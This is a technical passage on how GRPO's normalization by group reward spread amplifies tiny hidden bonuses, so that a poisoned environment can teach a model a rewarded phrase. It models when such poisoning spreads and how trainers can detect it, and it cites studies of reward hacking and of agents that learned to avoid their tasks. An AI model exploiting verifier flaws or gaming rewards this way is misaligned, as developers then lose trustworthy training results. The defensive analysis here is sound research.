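The slow start appears in the theory as the constant $c$. Mei and colleagues prove that the size of the gradient is at least the best answer's current probability times the remaining shortfall, and they give an example showing that no bound of this type can avoid depending on that probability. The wait can be far longer in tasks with several decisions in sequence. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2021) constructs a problem with only three actions in which the plain gradient method takes exponentially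 long, even with an exact gradient and a reasonable starting policy.

In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) rewarded language models for producing one exact movie quote. Qwen2-7B, which had a prior probability of about 3.5% for the quote, showed no progress for 40 steps and then learned it. Qwen3-1.7B, at about 0.5%, never learned it. These are different models of different sizes, so the starting rate may not be the only cause of the difference. The reward was also all or nothing, which is a much stronger incentive than a bonus of a few hundredths.

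### Why consistency matters more than size

When some programs fail, the phrase is also reinforced or penalized according to whether the code around it passes. If the phrase is unrelated to correctness, this effect averages out, as explained earlier, but in any one group it is noise that can hide the steady effect of the bonus.

The earlier example makes the comparison concrete, with a bonus of 0.1, a trait rate of 2%, a pass rate of 0.6 and groups of eight. The average push from one group is

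$$b\,p\,q(1-q)\,\frac{G-1}{G} = 0.1 \times 0.6 \times 0.0196 \times \frac{7}{8} \approx 0.0010.$$

The chance variation has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{G-1}{G^2}\,p(1-p)\,q(1-q)} \approx 0.023,$$

leaving out the small amount that the bonus itself adds. In a single group, the noise is 22 times as large as the push.

Averaging an update over 128 groups, or 1,024 answers, reduces the noise to 0.0020, about twice the push. The total push grows in proportion to the number of updates $n$, while the total from independent noise grows in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$, because positive and negative errors partly cancel. The two totals are equal after about four updates. After 100 updates, the pushes have raised the logit by about 0.10, roughly five times the 0.02 that noise has typically moved it in either direction, although the trait rate has risen only from 2.0% to 2.2%.

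The phrase would gain nothing on average from a much larger reward that it earned as often as it lost. The size of a consistent bonus still matters. The number of groups needed for the push to match the noise is

$$n = \frac{1-p}{p\,b^2\,(G-1)\,q(1-q)},$$

so halving the bonus quadruples the number of groups. It also doubles the length of the climb.

Noise matters most at the beginning. In the all-correct example with a bonus of 0.05, if noise raises the logit by 0.1 when the trait rate is 1%, the run needs about 190 fewer updates than the 2,429 it would otherwise take. The same increase at a trait rate of 50% would reduce the total by only about eight. Two runs with identical settings could therefore differ noticeably in when the phrase becomes common.

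### What the model leaves out

In real runs, many answers fail at the start. If the phrase is unrelated to correctness and the model can add it to any program, the push toward the phrase becomes $b\,p\,q(1-q)$, where $p$ is the pass rate. With $b=0.05$ and a constant pass rate of 0.6, the phrase takes about 4,050 updates to go from 1% to 90% of answers, compared with 2,429 when every answer passes. If the pass rate rises during training, the phrase spreads faster as the model improves.

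The phrase can fare worse when it appears in only one of several competing kinds of solution. Mei and colleagues simulate three answers with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. Subtracting 0.1 from each reward and dividing by 0.8 changes only the speed of training. The results are 1.125, 1 and 0, the rewards for a passing program with the phrase, a plain passing program and a failure. The failing answer starts at 94%. When the best answer starts at 5% and the second-best at 1%, the policy is close to optimal after 100 updates. With those two starting rates swapped, it takes more than 7,000 updates to leave the second-best answer. Training first reinforces the more common second-best answer while the best one loses probability, and only later shifts to the best one. Yao and colleagues found the same two stages in their three-answer simulations.

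Mei and colleagues show that, for these rewards, once the higher-reward answer is at least $1/(2b)$ times as common as the failing answer, its probability can only increase. At a bonus of 0.05, it must be at least ten times as common. A comment is closer to the first case than to this one, because the model can add it to almost any program.

A language model uses the same parameters for all prompts, so an update on one prompt changes the trait rate on others. A table with a separate logit for each prompt would have to learn the phrase again on every prompt.

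Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyze shared parameters under pass-or-fail rewards. They divide accepted answers into correct and wrongly accepted ones, but the algebra holds for any division, including programs with and without a phrase. The log-odds of one group against the other change at a rate of $p(1-p)$ times the sum of two terms, where $p$ is the pass rate. The first term grows with the group's share and is never negative. The second can have either sign, and is positive when the parameter change that favors the remaining accepted answers over rejected ones also favors the group. For a phrase with its own logit and no relation to correctness, the two terms cancel exactly. In a real network they need not cancel, so the phrase could become more or less common without any bonus until the pass rate reaches 1.

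Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, tracked the growth of *reward hacking*, in which a model exploits a flaw in the verifier instead of doing the task. In 325 coding runs with Qwen3 models of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, they recorded the step at which half of the answers were hacks. Runs with a higher initial rate of hacking did not always reach that point sooner. The timing also depended on the learning rate, the number of answers per prompt and the order of the prompts, and it varied by chance between repeated runs of the same recipe.

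Their simulator elaborates on the one-logit model by tracking the logits of three behaviors on each prompt and letting the results on one prompt affect the others. After fitting it to ten runs of the smaller model, they predicted the median takeover step for eight new recipes on the larger model with an average error of 11.3%, compared with 23.5% for estimates from five real runs of each recipe. This is good evidence that tracking logits is a useful way to describe training, as long as the simulator includes effects between prompts. The flaws in these environments made the difference between failing and passing, so the timings are weak evidence about a bonus of 0.05.

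Most trainers use the Adam optimizer or its variant AdamW, as Soubki and colleagues did in their language-model experiments. Adam divides each parameter's average recent gradient by the typical size of that gradient. If a parameter received gradients only from the bonus, Adam would move it at about the same speed for a bonus of 0.05 as for one of 0.5, and the $121/b$ rule would fail. In practice, the same parameters also receive much larger gradients from answers passing or failing. These increase the divisor, so the size of the bonus matters again. How close a real run comes to either extreme depends on how much the phrase and the task rely on the same parameters.

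Probability-ratio clipping would have no effect in the worked example, since no update changes the probability of including the phrase by more than about 5%, even with the natural gradient. Many trainers also clip the gradient itself, scaling it down when its overall size exceeds a limit. This slows the phrase's growth along with every other change but leaves the direction of the update unchanged. Soubki and colleagues clipped the gradient in the arithmetic experiment but not in the one on word problems.

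## How dividing by the group's spread removes the size of the bonus

The climb takes 2,429 updates if the trainer only subtracts the group's mean reward. GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation. When every answer in the group is correct, this division cancels the size of the bonus, so a bonus of 0.05 gives the phrase the same push as a bonus of 0.5.

### One wrong answer makes the difference

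With a bonus of 0.05, a group of eight programs might include four that fail, two that pass without the phrase "measure twice, cut once" and two that pass with it. Their rewards are 0, 1 and 1.05, and the failures account for nearly all of the spread. The standard deviation is 0.51, so dividing by it roughly doubles every difference, and the normalized reward of the programs with the phrase is 0.10 higher than that of the plain correct ones.

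Suppose instead that all eight programs pass and two contain the phrase. The rewards are 1 and 1.05, and the standard deviation is 0.022. After the division, the programs with the phrase are 2.31 ahead, almost 24 times as much as in the previous example.

| Group of eight | Standard deviation | Wrong | Plain correct | Correct with phrase | Gap due to phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 wrong, 2 plain, 2 with phrase | 0.513 | −1.00 | +0.95 | +1.05 | 0.10 |
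| 1 wrong, 5 plain, 2 with phrase | 0.336 | −2.64 | +0.33 | +0.48 | 0.15 |
| 6 plain, 2 with phrase | 0.022 | none | −0.58 | +1.73 | 2.31 |

One wrong answer is enough to keep the phrase's lead small, because the difference between 0 and 1 then sets the scale. When every answer is correct, the bonus alone sets the scale. Training also makes plain correct programs more probable in the two groups that contain a failure, but less probable in the all-correct group, where lacking the phrase puts them below the average.

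The cancellation is easy to see in symbols. If $m$ of the $G$ programs in an all-correct group contain the phrase, the mean reward is $1 + b\,m/G$, and the standard deviation is $b\sqrt{m(G-m)}/G$. Both the distance from the mean and the standard deviation are proportional to $b$, so

$$A_{\text{phrase}} = \sqrt{\frac{G-m}{m}}, \qquad A_{\text{plain}} = -\sqrt{\frac{m}{G-m}}.$$

With $m=2$ and $G=8$, these are +1.73 and −0.58. A group with two correct and six wrong answers gets the same two values under ordinary pass-or-fail rewards. In an all-correct group, GRPO therefore makes the same update it would make if the verifier checked only for the phrase.

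### How small the bonus can be

The small constant that implementations add to the denominator puts a floor under this effect. In verl-agent, an open-source framework for training language-model agents, the default is $10^{-6}$, according to Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*. With that constant, the gap between programs with and without the phrase is:

| Bonus | Gap, 4 of 8 wrong | Gap, all 8 correct |
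|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 2.31 |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 2.31 |
| 0.005 | 0.010 | 2.31 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 2.26 |
| 0.000001 | 0.000002 | 0.70 |

A bonus of one ten-thousandth of a point keeps 98% of its effect in the all-correct group. A larger constant in the denominator would weaken tiny bonuses more, but a constant of $10^{-4}$ would still leave an advantage gap of 2.30 at a bonus of 0.05. Some code computes the standard deviation with $G-1$ instead of $G$, which makes every advantage in a group of eight about 6% smaller and changes nothing else.

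Other reward terms matter more than the constant. Suppose the environment also has a length penalty, unrelated to the phrase, whose standard deviation within the group is 0.1. The penalty then accounts for most of the spread in all-correct groups, and a bonus of 0.05 gives the phrase a lead of about 0.49 instead of 2.31. The size of the bonus cancels out only when the bonus is the main source of spread, and in all-correct groups it is the only source if the recipe otherwise rewards only correctness.

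### The group-standard-deviation identity

Bay and Yearick prove a general result about the size of a GRPO update for one prompt. With pass-or-fail rewards and $k$ passing answers, each passing answer has an advantage of $\sqrt{(G-k)/k}$ and each failing answer has $-\sqrt{k/(G-k)}$. Multiplying each by the gradient direction $\psi$ of its answer and averaging over the group gives

$$g = \sigma\,(\bar\psi_{\text{pass}} - \bar\psi_{\text{fail}}), \qquad \sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}.$$

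The factor $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, the number GRPO divides by. The earlier formula for a trainer that only subtracts the mean has $\sigma^2$ instead. A group split four to four has $\sigma = 0.5$ and changes the policy the most. Bay and Yearick call a unanimous group, where $\sigma = 0$, *silent*.

Their proof covers only rewards of 0 and 1, but it extends to an all-correct group with a bonus, where the rewards also take just two values. Subtracting 1 and dividing by $b$ turns 1 and $1+b$ into 0 and 1, and GRPO's advantages do not change when all rewards shift or scale together. The update is then

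$$g = \frac{\sqrt{m(G-m)}}{G}\,(\bar\psi_{\text{phrase}} - \bar\psi_{\text{plain}}),$$

and Dr. GRPO's update is $b\,\frac{m}{G}\left(1-\frac{m}{G}\right)$ times the same difference. The bonus thus turns a silent group into one that teaches only the phrase.

In the model with one logit, the difference $\bar\psi_{\text{phrase}} - \bar\psi_{\text{plain}}$ is 1, so the push on the logit equals the factor in front of that difference. For very large groups, $m/G$ approaches the trait rate $q$, and the push approaches $\sqrt{q(1-q)}$ under GRPO and $b\,q(1-q)$ under Dr. GRPO. At a trait rate of 1% and a bonus of 0.05, the push is 0.0995 under GRPO and 0.0005 under Dr. GRPO, a ratio of about 200.

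Bay and Yearick, crediting Thrampoulidis and colleagues, also describe how the division changes the training objective. With large groups, Dr. GRPO increases the pass rate $p$, while GRPO increases $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$. This function is steepest near 0 and 1, so GRPO puts extra weight on prompts that the model almost never or almost always solves. In all-correct groups with a bonus, Dr. GRPO increases $b\,q$, where $q$ is the trait rate, and GRPO increases $2\arcsin\sqrt{q}$.

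### The climb from 1% to 90% again

With the push at $\sqrt{q(1-q)}$, the number of updates at step size 1 is

$$T = \int_{z_0}^{z_1}\frac{dz}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}} = \Big[\,2e^{z/2} - 2e^{-z/2}\,\Big]_{z_0}^{z_1}.$$

The bracketed term in the formula is −19.70 at a trait rate of 1% and 5.33 at 90%. The difference is about 25, so the trait rate takes about 25 updates to climb from 1% to 90%. The size of the bonus does not appear in the formula, so it does not affect this count.

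Groups of eight are slower because most of them contain no program with the phrase while it is rare. Bay and Yearick give the exact average of $\sigma$ over random groups, and their formula applies here with the trait rate in place of the pass rate:

$$\mathbb{E}[g] = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{m=1}^{G-1}\binom{G}{m}q^m(1-q)^{G-m}\sqrt{m(G-m)}.$$

At a trait rate of 1%, about 92% of groups of eight have no program with the phrase and so give no push. Nearly all the others have exactly one, whose advantage is 2.65. The average push is 0.026, about a quarter of the large-group value. By numerical integration, the climb takes about 50 updates.

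| Trait rate | Dr. GRPO, groups of eight | GRPO, groups of eight | GRPO, very large groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 2% | 1,175 | 20 | 6 |
| 2% to 10% | 994 | 17 | 8 |
| 10% to 50% | 304 | 6 | 5 |
| 50% to 90% | 304 | 6 | 5 |
| Total | 2,776 | 50 | 25 |

(Bonus 0.05, step size 1, every program passes. Rows do not add up exactly because of rounding.)

With groups of eight, the division makes the climb about 55 times shorter. At a bonus of 0.005, Dr. GRPO would need almost 28,000 updates, while GRPO would still need 50. With the division, going from 90% to 99% also takes about 37 updates instead of about 1,900, because the rare program without the phrase gets an advantage of −2.65.

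These figures are calculated with the one-logit model, not measured in a training run. The step size of 1 also favors GRPO slightly. When the model solves a prompt half the time, GRPO's updates are twice as large as Dr. GRPO's, so a trainer might double the learning rate when removing the division. That would halve Dr. GRPO's climb to about 1,400 updates, still far more than GRPO needs.

### How often a group is all-correct

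Real groups usually contain some wrong answers, and the phrase then depends on two kinds of push. In a group with $k$ passing answers and at least one failure, a small bonus gives the phrase an average push of

$$b\,q(1-q)\,\frac{k-1}{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}.$$

The push is zero when only one answer passes, because a lone correct answer in a group of eight has an advantage of 2.65 whether its reward is 1 or 1.05. In all-correct groups, the push is the average from the previous formula. The totals below weight each kind of group by its frequency, at a trait rate of 1% and a bonus of 0.05. They are in thousandths of a logit unit per group.

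| Pass rate | Share of groups all-correct | GRPO, from groups with failures | GRPO, from all-correct groups | Dr. GRPO, all groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.7% | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| 90% | 43% | 0.55 | 11.1 | 0.39 |
| 100% | 100% | 0 | 25.8 | 0.43 |

At a pass rate of 60%, fewer than one group in fifty is all-correct, yet these groups supply almost half of the push toward the phrase. At 90%, they supply 95%. GRPO's push toward the phrase is less than four times Dr. GRPO's at the lower pass rate and about thirty times at the higher one. A phrase could therefore spread slowly while the model is learning the task and quickly once it has mastered most prompts.

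The table gives every prompt the same pass rate. Actual datasets mix easy and hard prompts, which makes unanimous groups more common. Bay and Yearick measured how common they are on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 competition and textbook problems, using published results of 64 attempts by Llama-3.1-8B at each problem. They calculated that 44% of groups of eight would be unanimous, and got 43% when they drew groups directly from the recorded attempts. Larger groups are unanimous less often, but the rate is still 32% with 16 answers and 17% with 64.

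They report one combined rate for all-correct and all-wrong groups, but only all-correct groups can carry the bonus. They also report that the model solved 7.2% of the problems on every attempt and 4.0% on none, so between about 7% and 40% of all groups would be all-correct. Even at 7%, with a trait rate of 1%, the all-correct groups would push the phrase upward more than twice as hard as all the groups with failures combined.

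Training raises the share of all-correct groups. Bay and Yearick simulated GRPO for 150 steps, with groups of eight, on 6,000 one-logit prompts whose starting difficulty came from Big-Math. The share of unanimous groups rose toward 100% as the simulated policies learned to solve their prompts. In a real run they examined, the share of prompts with 32 correct answers out of 32 also rose, but leveled off below 100%. Their Llama model, a 2024 system with 8 billion parameters, would solve far fewer of these problems than current models, so a strong model might start training with many more all-correct groups than Llama did.

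### GRPO, Dr. GRPO and DAPO

DAPO, short for Decoupled Clip and Dynamic Sampling Policy Optimization, keeps GRPO's division and adds a filter. The trainer draws extra groups, discards the unanimous ones and fills the batch with the rest. Bay and Yearick describe the filter both as dropping groups whose accuracy is 0 or 1 and as dropping groups whose standard deviation is zero. These rules drop the same groups when rewards are pass-or-fail, but they can differ when there is a bonus. An all-correct group with two programs that contain the phrase has an accuracy of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.022, so the first rule drops it and the second keeps it.

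| Method | Group with failures, no bonus | All-correct group, no bonus | All-correct group, phrase in some answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | $\sigma$ | 0 | $\sigma_m$ |
| Dr. GRPO | $\sigma^2$ | 0 | $b\,\sigma_m^2$ |
| DAPO, filter on reward spread | $\sigma$ | replaced | $\sigma_m$ |
| DAPO, filter on accuracy | $\sigma$ | replaced | replaced |

(Size of the update, as a multiple of the difference between the average gradient directions. Here $\sigma_m = \sqrt{m(G-m)}/G$ for $m$ answers with the phrase.)

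A filter on reward spread makes poisoning more effective, because it discards the all-correct groups from clean environments and keeps those that carry a bonus. At a pass rate of 90% and a trait rate of 25%, it would keep 57% of the groups from a clean environment and 96% of those from a poisoned one. The poisoned environment would then make up a larger share of the batch than of the prompts. A filter on accuracy would remove every all-correct group and leave only the weak push from groups with failures. The trainer can apply that filter only if it receives the pass-or-fail result separately, since a reward of 1.05 doesn't show how much of it came from passing.

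Dropping the division, as Dr. GRPO does, is the simplest way to weaken the bonus, but the division can help with hard prompts. In Bay and Yearick's simulation, the quarter of prompts that started out hardest reached an average pass rate of 0.99 with GRPO and 0.88 with Dr. GRPO. A developer who cares most about hard problems therefore has a reason to keep dividing. DAPO learned fastest in the simulation but drew 3.5 times as many answers.

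### A reward whose weight made no difference

The most direct test of the cancellation comes from agents that failed their tasks. Wang trained Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks. An agent got a reward of 10 for completing a task and 0 for failing. At each step it also predicted its next observation, and it got a bonus whenever its prediction score improved. With a weight of 0.1, these bonuses could total at most 0.1 per episode, one hundredth of the reward for success.

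Agents failed often, so in many groups every agent failed and got the same task reward. The prediction reward supplied much of the remaining spread in these groups, so dividing by the standard deviation cancels that reward's weight for the same reason that it cancels $b$ in an all-correct group. Wang's trainer computed the standard deviation over all the steps of a group, up to about 200 values, which allows much larger advantages than eight values would. Advantages in all-fail groups reached ±5 to ±9 with the division and about ±0.1 without it.

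Wang then trained the 4-billion-parameter model with weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1. In all three runs, the advantages were between ±7.2 and ±9.1, with no trend, and the success rate fell to 1% or less. The agents had learned to stay where their predictions always came true instead of completing tasks. The comparison run without the prediction reward succeeded about half the time.

Removing the division from the 0.1 run, with everything else the same, raised the final success rate from 1.0% to 51.6%. A run with neither the division nor the prediction reward reached 52.6%. Wang also tested other ways of computing advantages. A method that divides by the standard deviation within smaller groups also collapsed. Three methods that do not divide by a group's standard deviation did not collapse, including one that divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch.

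This can happen even when the task scores in a group aren't all the same. In the easier version of WebShop, a simulated online store that gives graded scores, task scores varied little within a group, and the prediction reward lowered the success rate from 60.4% to 1.0%. With the reward but without the division, the success rate was 59.4%.

In a further run, Wang replaced the prediction reward with random numbers of the same variance, which the agent could not influence. Performance dropped to 23.4% but did not get stuck at zero. An amplified reward is thus most harmful when the model can earn it by changing its behavior, as it can by adding a phrase whenever it writes a comment. Wang also switched off the division 70 steps after one run had collapsed, but this did not undo the learned behavior, and the success rate stayed at zero at all eleven later checkpoints.

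Most of these runs used a single random seed, and all used one family of models. A small penalty for invalid actions also added to the spread in failed groups, and the test of three weights does not show how much of the pressure came from the penalty and how much from the prediction reward. The prediction reward also competed with the task, which a stock phrase does not do. The experiments are therefore strong evidence that dividing by a group's spread can cancel a reward's weight, but only indirect evidence of how quickly a phrase would take over.

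### Amplified differences in image generation

A similar problem appears in image generation, where a learned reward model scores each picture. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Pref-GRPO* that these models give nearly identical scores to similar images for the same prompt. Dividing by the small standard deviation then turns trivial differences into large advantages, an effect they call *illusory advantage*. Their analysis shows a factor of $1/\sigma$ in the gradient, but the differences in the numerator shrink along with $\sigma$, so the result is a steady push of normal size, as with the phrase.

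The image generator FLUX.1-dev was trained with two different reward models, using eight images per prompt. In both runs the score kept rising while the pictures got worse. One reward model led to unnaturally dark images. The other led to heavy oversaturation, and image quality collapsed at around step 160. The faster collapse came from the reward model whose scores differed less within a group, which fits the explanation. But the two reward models also differ in other ways, so this comparison alone does not isolate the cause.

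Their remedy replaces each score with a *win rate*. A second model compares every pair of images in the group, and each image's reward is the fraction of its comparisons that it wins. The best images score near 1 and the worst near 0, so tiny differences no longer determine the scale. They also tried computing win rates from the original scores of the dark-image reward model, without the second model, and the darkening became much milder. The overall score on their prompt-following benchmark rose from 63.6 to 64.3 with these win rates and to 69.5 with those from the second model.

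Converting the scores to win rates would make the problem worse for a bonus, because a program worth 1.05 beats a program worth 1 in every comparison, however small the difference. In the all-correct group of eight, the two programs with the phrase have win rates of 6/7 and the rest have 0, counting ties as no win, so the advantages are again +1.73 and −0.58. In the group with four failures, the win rates are 6/7 for programs with the phrase, 4/7 for plain correct programs and 0 for failures. The phrase's lead in advantage over plain correct programs grows from 0.10 to 0.77. Win rates would help only if the model making the comparisons had no preference for the phrase.

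### A change in what the model learns

The division can also change which behavior training favors most, as well as how fast the model learns it. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained Qwen3-4B to estimate the probability that disabling a gene would strongly affect a cell. The reward was the log-likelihood of the experiment's actual outcome. This reward is highest on average when the model reports the true probability.

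With GRPO, the model became highly overconfident. Its calibration error, the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, was 0.292. Removing the division reduced it to 0.036. Accuracy was 67% with the division and 68% without it, so a developer who watched only accuracy would have missed the problem. In a simulation with known probabilities, GRPO policies moved to the lowest or highest probability they could report.

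The cause is again that groups with little spread get as much weight as groups with a lot. Suppose the model mostly predicts probabilities above 50%. When the outcome is positive, all its answers earn similar rewards, and dividing by the spread magnifies the small benefit of being more confident. When the outcome is negative, the rewards are far apart, and the division shrinks the large penalty for overconfidence. The simulation gave almost the same results with one or ten updates per round of sampling, and with loose or tight probability-ratio clipping, so clipping did not prevent the bias.

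### Sparse and noise-free rewards

These results come from rewards that vary continuously, while a verifier usually returns 0 or 1. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* that this difference matters. They treat each reward as a true value plus noise. If the true values in a group are close together, noise makes up most of the standard deviation, and the division enlarges that noise. If the reward is reliable, the division enlarges real differences.

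They tested this by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 user prompts with a learned reward model, using three reward schemes with and without the division. Removing the division raised the win rate on AlpacaEval, an instruction-following benchmark, by 3.5 to 5.3 points in all three schemes. Diversity also improved. On creative-writing prompts, the win rate rose by almost 7 points in two schemes and fell by 0.9 in the third, which is within the margin of error. For math problems with rewards of 0 or 1, they conclude that the division has little effect because those rewards are sparse and free of noise.

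That conclusion fits the identity. With rewards of 0 and 1, GRPO and Dr. GRPO push each prompt in the same direction and differ only in how much weight they give it, and a unanimous group has no spread to enlarge. A bonus gives an all-correct group a spread when only some of its answers contain the phrase. The environment adds exactly 0.05 to the reward for the phrase every time, so in the model that Li and colleagues use, this spread comes entirely from real differences in reward. They consider the division helpful under that condition, but here it helps the language model learn the phrase.

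A mathematics or coding run with a hidden bonus would therefore look like a run in which the division is harmless. The standard deviation of rewards in all-correct groups would distinguish the two. A trainer that logs passes separately from rewards could flag every all-correct group with a nonzero standard deviation, which would reveal a bonus of 0.001 as clearly as a bonus of 0.5.

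## When the bonus is too small or the behavior too rare

Dividing by the group's standard deviation can make a bonus of 0.001 as effective as a bonus of 0.5, but the rewarded phrase doesn't always spread. The model must already write the phrase occasionally before it receives any reward for it, and the bonus must not be too small relative to other differences in reward. Even then, a strong KL penalty can stop the phrase from spreading fully.

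### Phrases the model never writes

The trainer can reward only what the model writes. At trait rate $q$, a share $(1-q)^G$ of groups contains no program with the phrase. At a trait rate of 0.1%, that is 99.2% of groups of eight, up from 92% at 1%. A lone program with the phrase has an advantage of $\sqrt{G-1}$ in an all-correct group, so the average push on the logit is about $q\sqrt{G-1}$, and the climb from a low starting rate $q_0$ takes roughly

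$$T_{\text{GRPO}} \approx \frac{1}{q_0\sqrt{G-1}}, \qquad T_{\text{Dr. GRPO}} \approx \frac{G}{(G-1)\,b\,q_0}$$

updates at step size 1. The division removes $b$ from the formula, but the starting rate stays.

| Starting rate | Groups of eight without the phrase | Updates to reach 90%, GRPO | Updates to reach 90%, Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92.3% | 50 | 2,800 |
| 0.1% | 99.2% | 390 | 23,500 |
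| 0.01% | 99.92% | 3,800 | 229,000 |

(Bonus 0.05, step size 1, every program passes.)

In a run of 500 updates, GRPO would fail to spread a phrase that starts in fewer than about 0.08% of programs, or one in 1,300. Larger groups lower that threshold, because a lone program with the phrase stands out more. With 64 programs per group, a phrase that starts at 0.01% takes about 1,300 updates to spread instead of 3,800. A higher learning rate also lowers the threshold.

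These are averages, and a very rare phrase may not appear at all. A run of 500 updates with 1,024 answers each produces 512,000 programs. If the model writes the phrase once in five million programs, the chance that it appears during the run is about one in ten. An exact four-word phrase in a code comment could easily be that rare, so the starting rates of 1% and 2% in the earlier examples are generous. A broad habit, such as using short variable names, is much more likely to start above 1%.

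### Raising and lowering the starting rate

To test the effect of the starting rate, Clay and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of each model to produce the movie quote more often and another to avoid it. They then trained all the copies by reinforcement learning with the same reward, which was 1 for an answer containing the exact quote, minus up to half for extra text, and 0 for anything else. They measured how often the quote appeared in 10,000 samples before and after training.

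| Model | Fine-tuned toward the quote | Unmodified |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 42.8% → 100% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen2-7B | 28.8% → 99.6% | 3.5% → 99.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 14.0% → 98.7% | 0.5% → 10.0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 8.0% → 92.5% | 0.3% → 0.7% |

All four copies trained to avoid the quote stayed at 0%. Each row holds the architecture and size fixed, so this is better evidence for the sampling condition than a comparison between different models. The largest model failed without help, while the smallest succeeded with it. The paper counts the unmodified Qwen3-1.7B as a failure, but it ended at twenty times its starting rate, which looks more like slow early learning than no learning.

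The results do not establish a single minimum starting rate for all tasks. In a second task, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct initially solved one competition problem in 3.9% of attempts. Training with a pass-or-fail reward raised this only to 10.2%, although a starting rate of 3.5% had been enough for the movie quote. After fine-tuning raised the starting rate on the problem to 26.6%, the same training raised it to 85.9%. Each figure for the competition problem comes from 128 samples, so 3.9% is five correct answers.

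Partial credit helped except where the target was too far away. For the quote, Clay and colleagues replaced the all-or-nothing reward with one based on edit distance, the number of single-character changes between an answer and the target. Qwen3-1.7B then reached 48.8% instead of 10%, but Qwen3-8B still never produced the quote, and Qwen2-1.5B reached only 7%. For the competition problem, a second language model gave credit for five intermediate steps, and the unmodified model reached 92.2%. The copy trained to avoid the correct answer never gave it, but its average reward rose to about 0.6, the credit for completing every intermediate step without the right result.

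A bonus for an exact phrase is all or nothing, so it is closer to the runs without partial credit. When a trait comes in degrees, such as the number of comments in a program, the model can improve on it from the start. A defender can therefore rely on rarity much more for specific strings than for general habits. The quote's reward was also a much stronger incentive than a small bonus. Without the division, a small bonus would need a higher starting rate than these runs needed.

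### Noise in the reward

A test suite gives the same program the same score every time. Other rewards are less exact. A language model acting as judge may score one answer slightly differently on each reading, and a test that depends on timing may fail at random. Suppose such noise adds a random amount with standard deviation $\tau$ to every reward in a large all-correct group. The variance of the rewards is then $\tau^2 + b^2 q(1-q)$, and after GRPO's division the lead of programs with the phrase is

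$$\frac{b}{\sqrt{\tau^2 + b^2 q(1-q)}}.$$

With no noise, $b$ cancels and the lead is $1/\sqrt{q(1-q)}$, or about 10 at a trait rate of 1%. But $b$ no longer cancels once the noise $\tau$ is about as large as $b\sqrt{q(1-q)}$, the spread that the bonus itself produces. This spread is small when the trait is rare, so even a little noise matters. At a bonus of 0.05 and a trait rate of 1%, the spread is 0.005, and noise of 0.01 cuts the lead from 10 to 4.5.

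| Noise $\tau$ | Lead of the phrase at a trait rate of 1% | Updates from 1% to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.05 | 25 |
| 0.05 | 1.00 | 125 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 245 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 1,215 |

(Bonus 0.05, step size 1, very large groups, every program passes.)

Once the noise is much larger than the bonus, the behavior takes about $121\,\tau/b$ updates to climb from 1% to 90%. The same rule holds for training without the division, except that $b$ replaces $b/\tau$, so halving the bonus doubles the wait in both cases. To finish the climb within 500 updates, the bonus must be at least about a quarter of the noise. A tiny bonus therefore stands out most clearly under an exact verifier, which developers have good reasons to prefer.

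Failures hide the bonus in much the same way. At a 60% pass rate, they give a large group a spread of 0.49, so the last row of the table also roughly describes a group with many failures.

*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that in a group of two answers, dividing by the standard deviation keeps only the sign of the difference between their rewards. If one of two passing programs contains the phrase and the verifier is exact, that program always gets the positive advantage, however small the bonus. If each reward instead has independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\tau$, the program with the phrase gets it with probability $\Phi\big(b/(\tau\sqrt{2})\big)$, where $b$ is the bonus and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. At a bonus of 0.05, this probability is 76% for $\tau = 0.05$ and 53%, close to chance, for $\tau = 0.5$.

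These thresholds for $b$ are predictions from formulas. The closest test is Wang's household agents, which collapsed at all three weights of the prediction reward. But they are at the low-noise end of the range, where the formula also predicts that the weight should not matter. A direct test would train the same model with several bonus sizes for one harmless phrase, at several noise levels.

### Low variance and noisy updates

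Noise also makes it harder to learn the task. In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) trained language-model agents on puzzles, navigation and other tasks, most of which take several turns. They found that agents can drift toward stock reasoning that hardly depends on the problem, and traced this to prompts whose attempts all earn similar rewards. On such prompts, the task reward contributes little to the update, while the KL penalty and an entropy bonus (a reward for keeping answers varied) stay at full strength.

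To test this, they used Sokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes onto targets. At each step they sorted the prompts by how much the rewards varied across 16 attempts, and they trained four models, each on one quarter of the prompts. The models trained on the two quarters with the most variation solved 21.1% and 19.5% of the puzzles, while the other two solved 10.7% and 11.0%. In a second experiment, on a navigation game, they made the agent's moves increasingly random, and success fell. Choosing the prompts with the most variable rewards helped until randomness reached about half of its maximum. The advantage disappeared at 80% to 100%, because most of the variation was then due to luck.

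*RAGEN-2* is less clear about prompts with almost no variation in reward. In the text, the task gradient for these prompts nearly vanishes, but in the corresponding figure's caption, the gradients are substantial and carry almost no useful signal. The paper's bound, under which the task gradient shrinks with the spread of rewards, applies to advantages without GRPO's division by the standard deviation. With that division, nearly tied groups should produce large updates.

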